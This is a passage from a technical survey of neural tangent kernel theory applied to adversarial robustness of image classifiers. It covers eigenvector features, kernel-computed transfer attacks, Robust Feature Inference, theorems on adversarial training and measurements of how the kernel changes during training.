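Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced this very general notion of a feature with one that can be computed. The matrix K(X,X) of a network's tangent kernel on n training inputs has eigenvectors v_i of length 1 with eigenvalues λ_i. Writing the inverse matrix in terms of them turns the fully trained predictor K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ Y into a sum of n features:

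f_i(x) = K(x,X) v_i (v_i · Y) / λ_i

On the training inputs, f_i takes the values v_i (v_i · Y), the component of the labels along v_i. The size of these values does not depend on the eigenvalue, but the slope of f_i between and around the inputs does.

A linear kernel, K(x, x′) = x · x′, shows why. Take two training inputs, (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), with labels 1.5 and 0.5. The kernel matrix has 1.01 on the diagonal and 0.99 off it. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 2, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 0.02. For a new input x = (a, b), the features are

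f₁(x) = (√2 a)(√2) / 2 = a

f₂(x) = (0.2b/√2)(1/√2) / 0.02 = 5b

At the training inputs, f₁ contributes 1 and f₂ contributes only ±0.5, but f₂ is five times as steep. Moving a training input by 0.1 can therefore bring f₂ to zero, while bringing f₁ to zero takes a move of 1. The training inputs hardly differ in b, so fitting the labels requires magnifying that difference, which happens through division by a small eigenvalue.

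The slope grows more slowly than 1/λ_i, because K(x,X) v_i is flatter when λ_i is small. For a linear kernel, the slope is exactly |v_i · Y|/√λ_i. In the example, the eigenvalues differ by a factor of 100 and the slopes by a factor of 5.

Tsilivis and Kempe score each feature as a classifier. They measure its usefulness by its accuracy on held-out images and its robustness by its accuracy after a fast gradient sign attack on that feature alone. A stronger attack might lower the accuracy further, so the robustness scores may be overestimates. Rescaling a feature changes neither score, so a steep slope lowers the robustness score only if the feature's values are small relative to the slope.

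With ten classes, v_i · Y is a list of ten numbers, and K(x,X) v_i multiplies all of them by the same factor. A single feature can therefore predict only two classes, those with the largest and smallest entries. Its accuracy on handwritten digits cannot be much above 20%, and Tsilivis and Kempe count a feature as useful if its accuracy is above 10%.

### Attacks computed from the kernel

Replacing K(x,X) with its input gradient in the explicit formula for the predictor gives ∇f_t(x), the predictor's input gradient at training time t. For labels of ±1, the fast gradient sign attack becomes

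x′ = x − ε y · sign(∇f_t(x))

An attacker needs the architecture, the training data and the image's label, but not the trained weights. The attacker can do most of the calculation before the network is trained.

Tsilivis and Kempe tested this on two-layer ReLU networks of width 1,000 and 10,000. They drew the first-layer weights with standard deviation 0.01, fixed the output weights at ±1, and trained by full-batch gradient descent for 100,000 steps at a small learning rate. One task was to classify MNIST digits, with a max-norm budget of 0.3. The other was to tell cars from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, using 5,000 training images of each and a budget of 8/255. For each dataset, they trained three networks from different random starts.

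The loss gradients of the networks and the kernel predictor pointed in very similar directions throughout training. Attacks from the kernel lowered the networks' accuracy about as much as attacks from the networks themselves, and by the end both reduced it to 0%. The similar gradients are better evidence, since two attacks of different quality can both reduce accuracy to 0%. The CIFAR-10 budget is also more demanding, because the budget for digit images allows a change of 0.3 in each of 784 pixels, which has a Euclidean length of 8.4, nearly that of a typical digit image.

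Networks with different random initializations had almost the same gradients, all close to the kernel predictor's. This explains why an adversarial example for one wide network also fools another with the same architecture, because both approximate the same kernel predictor. Ilyas and colleagues had proposed more broadly that different networks learn similar non-robust features from the data. Of the five architectures they compared, those that learned more from the relabelled images were also easier to fool with attacks made for another network.

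The experiments leave out variation from each network's random starting output, which Tsilivis and Kempe subtracted before taking measurements because the formula assumes a starting output of zero. In a network without paired weights, any of that output that remains after training contributes to the gradient, and an attacker cannot calculate this contribution from the kernel. Tsilivis and Kempe also tested transfer only in wide, lazily trained networks, and they call for a study across more architectures.

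### Which eigenvectors are robust

Tsilivis and Kempe studied the features of the exact infinite-width kernels for fully connected networks at five depths and convolutional networks at two. They computed each kernel on 10,000 training images, either MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 cars and aeroplanes, and scored the 100 features with the largest eigenvalues.

Features at the very top of the spectrum tended to be robust, and some had input gradients that a person can interpret. For the car and aeroplane images, the fourth feature appeared to capture the dominant colour and the fifth horizontal edges. Many of the other features among the first 100 were useful but lost nearly all their accuracy under attack, and their gradients looked like noise. There was no sharp boundary between robust and non-robust features, and the boxes around the robust ones in the published plots are arbitrary.

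*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024) reports a similar imbalance with principal components of images. For a classifier of CIFAR-10 cars and trucks, an attack confined to non-robust directions raised the test error from 22.3% to 26.5%, as did an unrestricted attack, while an attack confined to robust directions left it at 22.3%.

Because lazy training fits components with large eigenvalues first, a network learns most of its robust features early and adds fragile ones later. Accuracy can then keep improving while robustness declines. Hou and colleagues analysed early stopping, which relies on the same order, but in their setting the late components mainly fit noise. Here some of them help to classify new images, so stopping early reduces accuracy.

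Tsilivis and Kempe ranked all features by robustness and built predictors from only the most robust ones. For cars and aeroplanes, these predictors had some robustness, which rose with the number of features up to a point and then fell. For the ten digits, no selection of features gave a predictor that was both reasonably accurate and robust. This is probably because each feature can separate only two classes, so a ten-class predictor must add many features together, and a sum of robust features need not be robust.

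### A bound for features with large eigenvalues

In *Robust Feature Inference*, Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023) try to prove that the robust features are those with the largest eigenvalues λ_i. They assume that the kernel's input gradient changes at a limited rate, and conclude that a bounded perturbation changes f_i by at most a constant divided by λ_i. The ReLU tangent kernel does not satisfy the assumption, because its gradient jumps at the training inputs. The proof also treats the label term v_i · Y and the slope of K(x,X) v_i as constants, although both vary between eigenvectors.

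A standard inequality for kernels avoids these problems and gives a tighter dependence on the eigenvalue:

|f_i(x + δ) − f_i(x)| ≤ (|v_i · Y| / √λ_i) · √( K(x,x) − 2K(x, x+δ) + K(x+δ, x+δ) )

Either way, the result is an upper bound on how much a feature with a large eigenvalue can change, and it does not prove that features with small eigenvalues are fragile. Singh and colleagues checked their version on a linear model with 100 input coordinates and 1,000 examples, where features with larger eigenvalues changed less.

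The order can even be reversed under a max-norm attack budget. In the example from the lecture notes, a linear kernel's largest eigenvalue belongs almost entirely to the average of the d weak coordinates. The inputs have a mean square of 101 along that direction, compared with at most 1 along any other eigenvector. Yet the average is the fragile feature, because a change of 0.36 per coordinate reverses it. That change has a Euclidean length of 20, so the average is more robust than x₀ under a Euclidean budget. Tsilivis and Kempe used max-norm attacks, so their finding that the top features are robust is a fact about the image collections they tested, and the bound does not guarantee it for other data.

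### Robust Feature Inference

Singh and colleagues turned the idea into a defence for networks that are already trained. Let φ(x) be the signals in the last hidden layer and β the output weights for one class. The matrix of average products of these signals has eigenvectors u_i with eigenvalues μ_i. Robust Feature Inference gives each direction the score

μ_i (β · u_i)²

and keeps the highest-scoring directions for each class, usually as many as there are classes. It then projects the output weights onto the directions it has kept. The network needs no retraining and runs as fast as before.

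The score comes from a theorem that assumes the labels equal the network's output plus independent noise, and that φ has a bounded Lipschitz constant. The theorem shows that a feature's usefulness under attack is at least its ordinary usefulness minus a penalty for the attack. The penalty is the same for every projection, so choosing the projection with the best bound means choosing the most useful directions.

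If β is the least-squares fit to the training labels, the score does not depend on the eigenvalue. It equals (v_i · Y)²/n, where v_i is the matching eigenvector of the kernel matrix for φ. Changing the labels in the two-input example to 1.5 and −0.5 makes the features 0.5a and 10b. The steep feature, 10b, then scores 1 and the flat feature, 0.5a, scores 0.25, so the method would keep the fragile steep feature first.

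In practice the method brings small gains. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a PGD attack of 8/255 aimed at the modified network, Singh and colleagues measured these accuracies in per cent:

| Original training | No attack, before → after | PGD attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3 → 88.5 | 1.0 → 4.4 |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.5 → 83.2 | 42.2 → 43.3 |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 81.2 → 80.7 | 51.9 → 53.5 |

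Under AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks, the accuracy of an adversarially trained WideResNet rose from 59.5% to 60.7%. Applying the projection one layer earlier lowered the PGD-trained ResNet's robust accuracy from 42.2% to 36.1%. The defence therefore adds a little to adversarial training but cannot replace it.

The evidence for these gains comes from Singh and colleagues' own tests, and defences of this general type have a poor record. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-Time Defenses*, examined methods that adjust the network or the input for each test image. None clearly improved on an unadjusted network, and some made it weaker. Robust Feature Inference changes the weights once and then leaves them fixed, so it is easier to attack properly and its results are more credible. Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided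 Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, obtained similar gains with a related method that keeps only the neurons most important to the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, their average gain was 2.6% on a standard benchmark and about 1.5% under attacks designed against the defence.

### Dependence on the kernel and the data

Width and the random draw of the weights do not affect these features, because the infinite-width kernel is the same for every draw. The kernel does depend on depth, but Tsilivis and Kempe's plots of usefulness against robustness changed little between depths or between fully connected and convolutional kernels. For fully connected ReLU networks, this is consistent with Hou and colleagues' result that the kernel's function space is the same at every fixed depth. Tsilivis and Kempe's comparison stopped at five layers, so it provides little evidence about very deep networks.

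The eigenvectors also depend on the training set, so adding images changes the features. Because the eigenvectors are perpendicular by construction, the separation into robust and fragile features may look cleaner than the patterns in the images are. Computing kernel derivatives is computationally demanding, so the visualizations were limited to simple architectures, and both datasets consist of small images.

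The most serious limitation is that the analysis assumes a fixed kernel. In networks of practical size, the tangent kernel changes during training, as Tsilivis and Kempe measured in adversarially trained networks, so the network may end up using different features from those it started with. Even when the weights can change, *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that ordinary training of a two-layer convolutional network can learn mainly non-robust features if the robust features in the data are sparse and the non-robust ones are dense. In that setting, the non-robust features dominate learning instead of being learned late, so the order in which a network learns the two kinds depends on the structure of the data.

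## Adversarial training analysed with fixed kernels and near initialization

During adversarial training, the weights can stay close enough to their initial values for the tangent kernel to remain fixed. However, the explicit solution for lazy training no longer applies, because the attack changes the training inputs. Theorists have handled this in different ways, and their results disagree about the outcome of long adversarial training.

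### The kernel at attacked inputs

Let x_i′(t) be the perturbed version of the training input x_i that the attack finds at time t. With squared error and one output, gradient flow now changes the output at x at the rate

df_t(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σ K_t(x, x_i′(t)) (f_t(x_i′(t)) − y_i)

Even if K_t is a fixed function K, the matrix of kernel values between attacked inputs keeps changing.

Adversarial training also lets the network learn a larger set of functions. The network can combine kernel functions centred on every attacked input used in training, rather than only the n centred on the training inputs, so it can learn to give the right label at many points around each training input.

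### Convergence to the best robust loss near the start

Gao and colleagues avoid solving this equation by treating adversarial training as online learning, a repeated game. In each round, a learner chooses weights w_t, an opponent chooses a loss function, and the learner takes a gradient step. If the losses are convex in the weights, then by a standard result the learner's average loss over T rounds exceeds that of any fixed choice w* by at most about DG/√T, where D is the distance from the start to w* and G is the largest gradient length.

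The bound holds however the opponent chooses the losses, so the attack can be a heuristic such as PGD. An attack computed against w_t raises the loss of w* no higher than the worst attack on w* does, so the average training loss under attack is at most the robust loss of w* plus DG/√T.

A network's loss is nearly convex in its weights where the network is nearly linear in them. Gao and colleagues consider ReLU networks of width m with H trained weight matrices, each within R/√m of its start. In this range, the weights' total distance from their start, D, is at most R√(H/m), and the gradient norm, G, is about √(mH), so DG is about RH. About R²H²/η² steps are then enough for the loss under the training attack to come within η of the best robust loss in the range. The theorem requires the weights to be projected back into the range after each step and the width to be at least of order R⁹H¹⁶/η⁷,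 which is about 4 × 10¹⁴ for three trained matrices, R = 1, η = 0.1 and a constant of 1.

Even the best robust loss in the range may be high. Gao and colleagues prove that a robust solution exists, but the bounds in their proof grow exponentially with the input dimension.

### Polynomial width for separated data

In *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) removed the exponential dependence on the input dimension d for two-layer ReLU networks, without needing the projection step. They assume that all inputs have length 1, any two of the n training inputs are at least s apart, and the attacker moves an input by at most ε. With γ = s(s − 2ε), a width polynomial in d and (n/η)^(1/γ) is enough for adversarial training to reach a loss below η against the attack used in training.

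The proof constructs a robust function and shows that a wide network can represent it without moving far from its start:

f*(x) = Σ y_i q(x_i · x)

Here q is a polynomial that approximates a step from 0 to 1. For unit vectors, x_i · x equals 1 − ‖x_i − x‖²/2. An attacked version of x_i therefore has an inner product of at least 1 − ε²/2 with x_i and at most 1 − (s − ε)²/2 with any other training input. The step must fit between these bounds, which are γ/2 apart. Since errors from n terms can add up, q must be accurate to about η/n, which requires a degree of roughly log(n/η)/γ. The required weights grow exponentially with the degree, which produces the factor (n/η)^(1/γ).

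The polynomial depends strongly on the separation between inputs. With n = 50,000, η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the factor is about 14,000 for inputs 1.22 apart, the typical distance between random inputs in this setting. If the closest pair were only 0.3 apart, the factor would be about 10⁹⁵. Zhang and colleagues sampled 500 CIFAR-10 training images and found that few were very close to another training image. They suggest leaving those out and counting them as errors.

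### The capacity that robust fitting requires

Gao and colleagues also asked how rich a family of networks must be to fit any labels robustly. They measured richness by the VC dimension, the largest number of points the family can label in every possible way. Fitting any labels on n points requires a VC dimension of at least n, and a four-layer network with a VC dimension of order n log n can do it. Fitting them robustly, with the same label throughout a ball around each of n separated points, requires a VC dimension of at least order nd.

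The factor d has a geometric explanation. If d points lie close together in general position, a hyperplane can divide them in any way. At this scale, the surfaces of two neighbouring balls look almost like a hyperplane, so one ball can cover the points on one side and the other ball the rest. A family that can label the two balls differently can therefore label the d points in any way. With n balls, this works for n/2 separate groups, or nd/2 points in total.

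The result has the same order as Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness but does not involve noise. The family must handle every arrangement of separated points and every labelling, so a particular dataset may need much less capacity. Gao and colleagues add that in experiments, extra capacity improved robust training loss much more than robustness on new inputs.

### Low robust training loss and vulnerable test inputs

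The convergence theorems guarantee low loss only within balls around the training inputs, and in high dimensions a new input usually lies outside all of them. For example, f* has almost no robust training loss, but at an input far from every training example, all the terms q(x_i · x) are close to zero. The output is then also close to zero, and a tiny change to the input can reverse its sign.

Practical networks show a large gap of this kind. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2023), in *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective*, cite an adversarially trained residual network with robust accuracy of 96% on CIFAR-10 training images and 47% on test images.

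Wang and colleagues' theorem applies to any input fixed before the weights are drawn, including a training input, so the difference between training and test inputs does not fully explain why they found adversarial examples in every network near initialization. The theorem does not cover Zhang and colleagues' networks because their weights can move further. With first-layer weights rescaled to a starting variance of 1, each weight vector can move by up to R/m^(1/6), compared with C₀/√m in Wang and colleagues' theorem. For a width m of one million and R = C₀ = 1, these limits are 0.1 and 0.001. Zhang and colleagues also use small output weights, which make the starting function shrink towards zero as the network widens. Both networks count as lazy, so laziness alone does not determine whether a robust fit to the training data is possible.

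### Closed-form dynamics for very wide networks

Robust accuracy on test images often rises early in adversarial training and then falls, a pattern known as robust overfitting. Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, explain it with an explicit formula for networks of any fixed depth with smooth activations.

They replace the fixed attack budget with an attack that follows the gradient of the loss for a limited time. The strength s_i(t) of the attack on example i is the product of this time and the attack's step rate. They then linearize the network in two ways. They evaluate the tangent kernel at the clean inputs instead of the attacked ones, and they keep the input gradient at its starting value. Let g_i be the squared length of that gradient at x_i. As the attack moves the input, the error f − y grows at a rate proportional to itself, so the attack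 multiplies the error on example i by

e^(g_i s_i(t))

Adversarial training therefore becomes ordinary training in which each example has its own speed. Averaged over random starts, the infinitely wide network follows

f_t(x) = K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−K(X,X) Ξ(t)/n)) Y

Adversarial training follows the same formula as ordinary training, but with the time t replaced by a diagonal matrix Ξ(t), whose i-th entry is the integral of e^(g_i s_i) from 0 to t. As training continues, every entry of Ξ grows without limit and the exponential term in the formula goes to zero. If the attack is weak enough for the entries to grow at comparable rates, the network converges to the same kernel interpolant as in ordinary training and loses any robustness it had gained. Fu and Wang conclude that early stopping works because it preserves the effect of Ξ.

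The formula depends on an unusual limit where the input dimension d goes to infinity along with the widths while the number of examples stays fixed. If pixel values keep their typical size, an image's length grows as √d, but the attack's length stays bounded. The attack can still change the output, but the kernel's values are nearly the same for attacked and clean inputs. The gradient of the learned part of the function also becomes negligible compared with that of the random starting function, so the attack exploits only the starting gradient. CIFAR-10 is far from this limit because it has many more training images than input coordinates.

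In a fully connected network of infinite width, g_i depends only on the length of x_i. If all inputs have the same length and the attack is equally strong on each, Ξ(t) in the formula is a multiple of the identity matrix. Adversarial training then passes through exactly the same functions as ordinary training, only faster, so any benefit besides speed must come from differences between examples.

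The loss of robustness at the end comes from the squared error, which makes the gradient that drives the attack proportional to f(x_i) − y_i. Once the network fits a clean label exactly, this gradient is zero and the attack cannot leave its starting point. PGD with a random start and a fixed budget does not stall in this way, and adversarially trained networks in practice keep some robustness. The residual network that Kumano and colleagues cite kept 47% robust accuracy on test images, whereas an ordinary network would have almost none. Fu and Wang's theory reproduces the downward trend late in training, but it predicts the wrong endpoint for such networks.

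### Learning the training speeds

Fu and Wang turned the formula into an algorithm, Adv-NTK, which treats the diagonal entries of Ξ as adjustable parameters. They built the kernel from 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and fitted the entries by adversarial training on another 2,000. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent on the test images under a PGD attack with a max-norm budget of 8/255:

| Network | Finite network, adversarial training | Infinite width, ordinary training | Infinite width, Adv-NTK |
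|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 26.9 | 2.8 | 23.5 |
| Fully connected, 5 layers | 21.1 | 4.7 | 21.9 |
| Fully connected, 10 layers | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.2 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers | 12.6 | 1.3 | 26.8 |
| Convolutional, 10 layers | 10.0 | 3.5 | 13.1 |

The gains over the ordinary kernel show that adjusting the speed of each example can make a kernel predictor more robust. They are weaker evidence for the theory of robust overfitting, because Adv-NTK chooses the entries directly to resist attacks on held-out images, while adversarial training produces them as a by-product. Adv-NTK often matched or beat the finite networks' robust accuracy at the end of training, but it did not beat their best during training. Fu and Wang suspect that the finite networks' nonlinear behaviour adds robustness that the linearized theory leaves out.

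The ordinary kernel's robust accuracy rose with depth. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, it increased from 9.9% with three fully connected layers to 24.4% with ten. With Adv-NTK at 8/255, robust accuracy fell as depth increased. The effect of depth therefore depends on the training method, even at infinite width.

### Overfitting in kernel regression

Zhang and Li (2023), in *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, keep the attack budget and study the function that minimizes the adversarial loss plus a penalty λ‖f‖², where ‖f‖ is the norm of the kernel's function space. They let the budget ε and the penalty λ go to zero together. In a suitable range of λ, the solution approaches a function that fits the labels and, among all such functions, minimizes

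ε² · (mean squared input gradient at the training inputs) + λ‖f‖²

The first term appears because an attack on an exactly fitted example creates an error of about ε times the gradient's length. If λ is much larger than ε², the solution is close to the ordinary kernel interpolant. If λ is much smaller than ε², the function becomes flat at every training input. It then satisfies n conditions on its values and nd on its slopes, a total of the same order as Gao and colleagues' capacity bound.

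Forcing a function to be flat at the training inputs can make it steeper between them. For example, among functions that equal 0 at input 0 and 1 at input 1, the one with the smallest integral of its squared second derivative is a straight line with slope 1. If the function must also be flat at both inputs, the minimizer is 3x² − 2x³, whose slope reaches 1.5 halfway between them.

Zhang and Li show that in the cases they analyse, adversarial training without suitable regularization can give a larger test error and Lipschitz constant than ordinary kernel regression, while a well-chosen regularization parameter λ makes both smaller. They see early stopping as a form of regularization.

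In this analysis, training ends at a different function than in Fu and Wang's, although both use a fixed kernel. The function remains robust to tiny attacks at the training inputs but does worse elsewhere. This result agrees better than Fu and Wang's with the large gap between robust training and test accuracy. However, the limit covers only very small attack budgets on a fixed dataset.

### More random features can reduce robustness

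Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, calculated exactly how the width m affects an adversarially trained random features model. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, and each label is a linear function of the input, with slope 1, plus noise of variance σ². The first-layer weights are random unit vectors, the activation is a ReLU shifted to have mean zero, and the output weights are trained to minimize the squared error under a Euclidean attack of length ε. The width m, the number of examples n and the input dimension d grow in proportion, while ε stays constant.

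In this limit, the input gradient has nearly the same length at almost every input, and this length is the Sobolev seminorm S. An attack increases the absolute error by εS, to first order. The error without an attack is approximately Gaussian with some variance E, so averaging the square of the increased error gives

adversarial risk = E + 2√(2/π) · εS√E + ε²S²

Adversarial risk here is the mean squared error under attack. To find E and S, Hassani and Javanmard replace the nonlinear features with Gaussian ones that have the same correlations, then reduce training to an optimization over five numbers. Simulations with d = 100 and n = 300 agreed closely with the resulting curves.

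Without an attack, the test error peaks when the width m equals n and is lowest at infinite width. Under attacks with ε up to 0.5, with three examples per input coordinate and no noise, the risk is instead lowest at a finite width above n and rises beyond it. With ε = 0.1 and far more examples per coordinate, in some settings the risk either increases over the whole plotted range of m/n or is lowest at a width below n. The peak also moves to larger widths as the attack becomes stronger.

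For ε of 1 or more, the trained model has a higher risk at every width than a model that always outputs zero. An attack of length 1 is strong enough to shift the output of the true linear function by one standard deviation. With σ² = 0.5 and ε = 1, even the true function has a risk of 2.63, compared with 1.5 for the zero function. The results for weaker attacks are therefore better evidence that width can do harm.

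This does not contradict the law of robustness, because a robust model does not have to interpolate the training data. A narrower model may trade some training error for a smaller slope. The result is also specific to its setting. The target is linear, so a wide model has little to gain from extra features. The first layer is fixed, and training uses neither early stopping nor a substantial penalty on the weights.

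### Mean-field analysis of early training

Kumano and colleagues study how the first steps of adversarial training change the weights of a deep network. They use mean-field theory, which describes a wide random network by the variances of its signals and weights. All L trained layers have width m, and fixed random matrices connect them to the input and output. The training loss is an ordinary loss plus the largest change an attack can cause in the output.

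Let the weights have variance v/m, so that He initialization corresponds to v = 2. If an attack can change each pixel by ε, the largest change in any output is about

ε √(2d/π) · (v/2)^(L/2)

At v = 2 this equals the value calculated earlier for a single neuron. Kumano and colleagues present the formula as an upper bound, but their proof applies the gradient's distribution at one input to a maximum over all inputs. It is safer to treat the formula as an estimate, and their experiments on wide random networks support that estimate.

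The estimate depends on the weights only through their mean square, so its derivative with respect to each weight is proportional to that weight. Adversarial training therefore shrinks all the weights, as a penalty on their size would. From He initialization, the early change is

v/2 ≈ 1 − ct/m

where c is proportional to ε√d. The shrinkage is slower in wider networks, because each weight contributes less to the attack's effect.

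In a plain network without residual connections, the mean squared training gradient changes by a factor of v/2 with each layer it passes backwards through. Over L layers the factor is (1 − ct/m)^L, or about 1 − cLt/m at first. A deep, narrow network can therefore lose its gradient during adversarial training even if its initial variance was correct. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.3, a plain 20-layer network could not be trained at width 256 but could at width 512. Fu and Wang's adversarially trained 8- and 10-layer fully connected networks also stayed at 10% robust accuracy, which is chance level. This is consistent with the same mechanism.

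In a residual network, the residual connection contributes 1 and the layer adds v/2, so the factor is 1 + v/2. Shrinking the weights brings the factor closer to 1 but never below it, so shrinking cannot make the gradient vanish. Residual networks therefore don't need a carefully chosen starting variance. If the weights start so large that the gradients explode, adversarial training can shrink them into the trainable range, provided the early-training approximation holds for long enough. Kumano and colleagues could not test this case.

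They also conclude that adversarial training reduces a network's capacity, which they measure by the Fisher–Rao norm. This norm adds up the squared effects on the outputs of changing the weights in proportion to their size. For a plain network without biases, they find that it changes per output as

L − cL²t/m

Depth thus increases the initial capacity but speeds up its loss, and keeping the loss under control requires the width to grow as L².

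The calculation ignores interactions between different weights. With them included, the norm of a bias-free ReLU network is exactly L² times the squared length of its output, because multiplying all the weights by a number a multiplies the output by a^L. The decline therefore reflects a shrinking output, which need not limit the functions the network can learn.

After full training, width mattered much more than depth in Kumano and colleagues' experiments. They trained residual networks adversarially on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), then measured robust accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack with a max-norm budget of 0.1:

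| Width | MNIST, 5 layers | MNIST, 20 layers | Fashion-MNIST, 5 layers | Fashion-MNIST, 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 13.8 | 8.7 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| 250 | 45.8 | 48.1 | 33.1 | 34.0 |
| 500 | 79.2 | 73.4 | 51.7 | 50.8 |
| 1,000 | 89.8 | 87.9 | 67.9 | 66.8 |

On MNIST, a 5-layer network of width 250 had a robust accuracy of 45.8%, compared with 8.7% for a 20-layer network of width 125 with the same number of trained weights. The theory covers only early training, so it does not prove this result. The fixed input matrix may also explain part of the difference. At widths below 784, this matrix discards some of the information in the image, while an attacker can concentrate the perturbation on the directions that remain.

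Kumano and colleagues consider their results compatible with Wu and colleagues' conclusion about width and stability, because width can both preserve capacity and make outputs more sensitive. They suggest that the dataset and architecture determine which effect is larger.

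## How the tangent kernel changes when finite networks are adversarially trained

Fixed-kernel theories assume that the tangent kernel keeps its initial value throughout adversarial training. Researchers can test this in a finite network by computing the kernel from the weights at different points in training. Studies of image networks found that the kernel changes greatly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then much more slowly. Classifiers that use the later kernel can be far more accurate and robust than those that use the initial one.

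### Measuring a kernel that moves

The empirical tangent kernel of a finite network is the kernel K_t defined earlier, computed from the network's weights w_t at time t. A network with ten classes has one kernel per output, and researchers usually average them. They compute the kernel matrix on a few hundred training images because the full matrix for CIFAR-10 would have 50,000 rows per output.

Kernel distance treats two kernel matrices as long lists of numbers and measures the angle between them:

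distance(K, K′) = 1 − (sum of K_ij K′_ij) / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖)

Here ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. The distance is zero if one matrix is a positive multiple of the other, so growth in overall size does not affect it. The kernel velocity is the distance between the kernels at consecutive epochs.

Alignment with the labels is the cosine between K and the matrix with entries y_i y_j. With labels of ±1, these entries are 1 for two images of the same class and −1 otherwise. High alignment means a training step on one image also moves the outputs for other images in the right direction. With more than two classes, kernel specialization is the alignment of each class's kernel with that class's labels, divided by the average alignment of all the class kernels with those labels. A value of 1 means the kernels have not specialized.

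Two further quantities describe the eigenvalues λ_i. Concentration is the share of the sum of squared eigenvalues that comes from the largest ones, usually the top 20. Effective rank is

exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), with p_i = λ_i / Σ λ_j

which equals n for n equal eigenvalues and 1 if only one eigenvalue is nonzero.

*Deep learning versus kernel learning*, an empirical study from 2020, used such measurements to propose that ordinary training has two phases. In the first, the kernel changes quickly and the network learns features. In the second, the kernel is nearly constant and training is approximately lazy.

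### Earlier stability and a more concentrated spectrum

Tsilivis and Kempe compared ordinary and adversarial training over 200 epochs, using a small convolutional network on MNIST and a deeper one, with six convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10. The attack was PGD with 20 steps and a max-norm budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

Under both ordinary and adversarial training, the kernel rotated quickly at first and then slowed down. Under adversarial training it rotated further, but stopped rotating and growing after a few epochs. Under ordinary training it kept growing until its norm was orders of magnitude larger than under adversarial training. Tsilivis and Kempe suggest that a robust network should less readily treat two images as similar.

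The difference in norm is limited evidence about features, because the norm also depends on the scale of the weights. Multiplying all the weights of a bias-free ReLU network with L layers by a positive number a multiplies the kernel by a^(2L−2). The CIFAR-10 network has seven layers including the output layer, so increasing all its weights by 47% would make the kernel about 100 times larger without changing any predicted class.

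Under adversarial training, the top 20 eigenvalues' share of the spectrum, which does not depend on the kernel's scale, rose early and stayed well above its level under ordinary training. The corresponding eigenvectors also rotated substantially. Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that adversarial training both changes the most robust features and gives them more weight. However, they inferred that the top features of the adversarially trained kernel tend to be robust. They did not attack those features individually, and had established this tendency only for the fixed kernels of infinitely wide networks.

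Concentration also depends on the kind of attack used in training. When they trained on MNIST with the one-step fast gradient sign method, concentration fell below its level under ordinary training. They link this to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained against a one-step attack suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks.

A nearly constant kernel suggests that adversarial training could continue on the network's linear approximation. Tsilivis and Kempe tried this on CIFAR-10, switching to the approximation after 0, 25 and 50 epochs. Training did not collapse but seemed to stagnate, and the gap between ordinary and robust accuracy was larger the earlier they switched.

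### Robustness inherited from the kernel

In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022) separated the kernel's contribution from that of the classifier built on it. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for up to 100 epochs, with a max-norm budget of 4/255 in the main experiments. The kernel neared its final form within about 30 epochs under both ordinary and adversarial training, but the two final forms differed. When they switched from ordinary to adversarial training at epoch 50, the kernel changed again, though much less than at the start. The kernel from ordinary training is therefore closer to the adversarial one than to the initial one.

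They then froze the kernel at epoch t and trained a new classifier on it:

f_centred(x; w) = ∇f(x; w_t) · (w − w_t)

This is the first-order Taylor expansion around w_t without the term f(x; w_t). The new classifier's output starts at zero, so it keeps the kernel but none of the earlier predictions. Loo and colleagues also froze the running averages in the batch normalization layers, because changes in them would alter the kernel.

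The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, with robust accuracy measured under PGD at 4/255:

| Frozen kernel | Clean images in second stage: ordinary / robust accuracy | Adversarial training in second stage: ordinary / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At initialization | 34.1 / 0.0 | 10.5 / 6.3 |
| After 100 epochs of ordinary training | 85.1 / 41.4 | 84.9 / 76.2 |
| After 100 epochs of adversarial training | 79.7 / 55.5 | 81.2 / 57.5 |

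Adversarial training without a frozen kernel reached 81.6% ordinary and 51.8% robust accuracy. A classifier that used the adversarially trained kernel but was trained only on clean images was thus slightly more robust than the network that produced the kernel. Using the kernel from epoch 10 of adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 62.1%. At a budget of 8/255, the final adversarial kernel gave 49.2% robust accuracy, compared with 35.8% for the original network.

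Even the kernel from ordinary training supported a robust accuracy of 41.4%, although this figure varied considerably over the three runs (±9.8 points). The ordinarily trained network itself had practically no robustness. The equation for gradient flow suggests why. With squared error, integrating it over training time gives

f_T(x) = f_0(x) − (1/n) ∫ Σ K_t(x, x_i) (f_t(x_i) − y_i) dt

where the integral runs from 0 to T. Each kernel K_t contributes in proportion to the errors that remain at time t. Early kernels are not robust, but they act while the errors are large. By the time the kernel has become more robust, the network has fitted most of the labels and the later kernels add little. Loo and colleagues' measurements support this explanation: when they linearized the network after epoch 30, further training hardly changed its output.

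### Adversarial training on a frozen learned kernel

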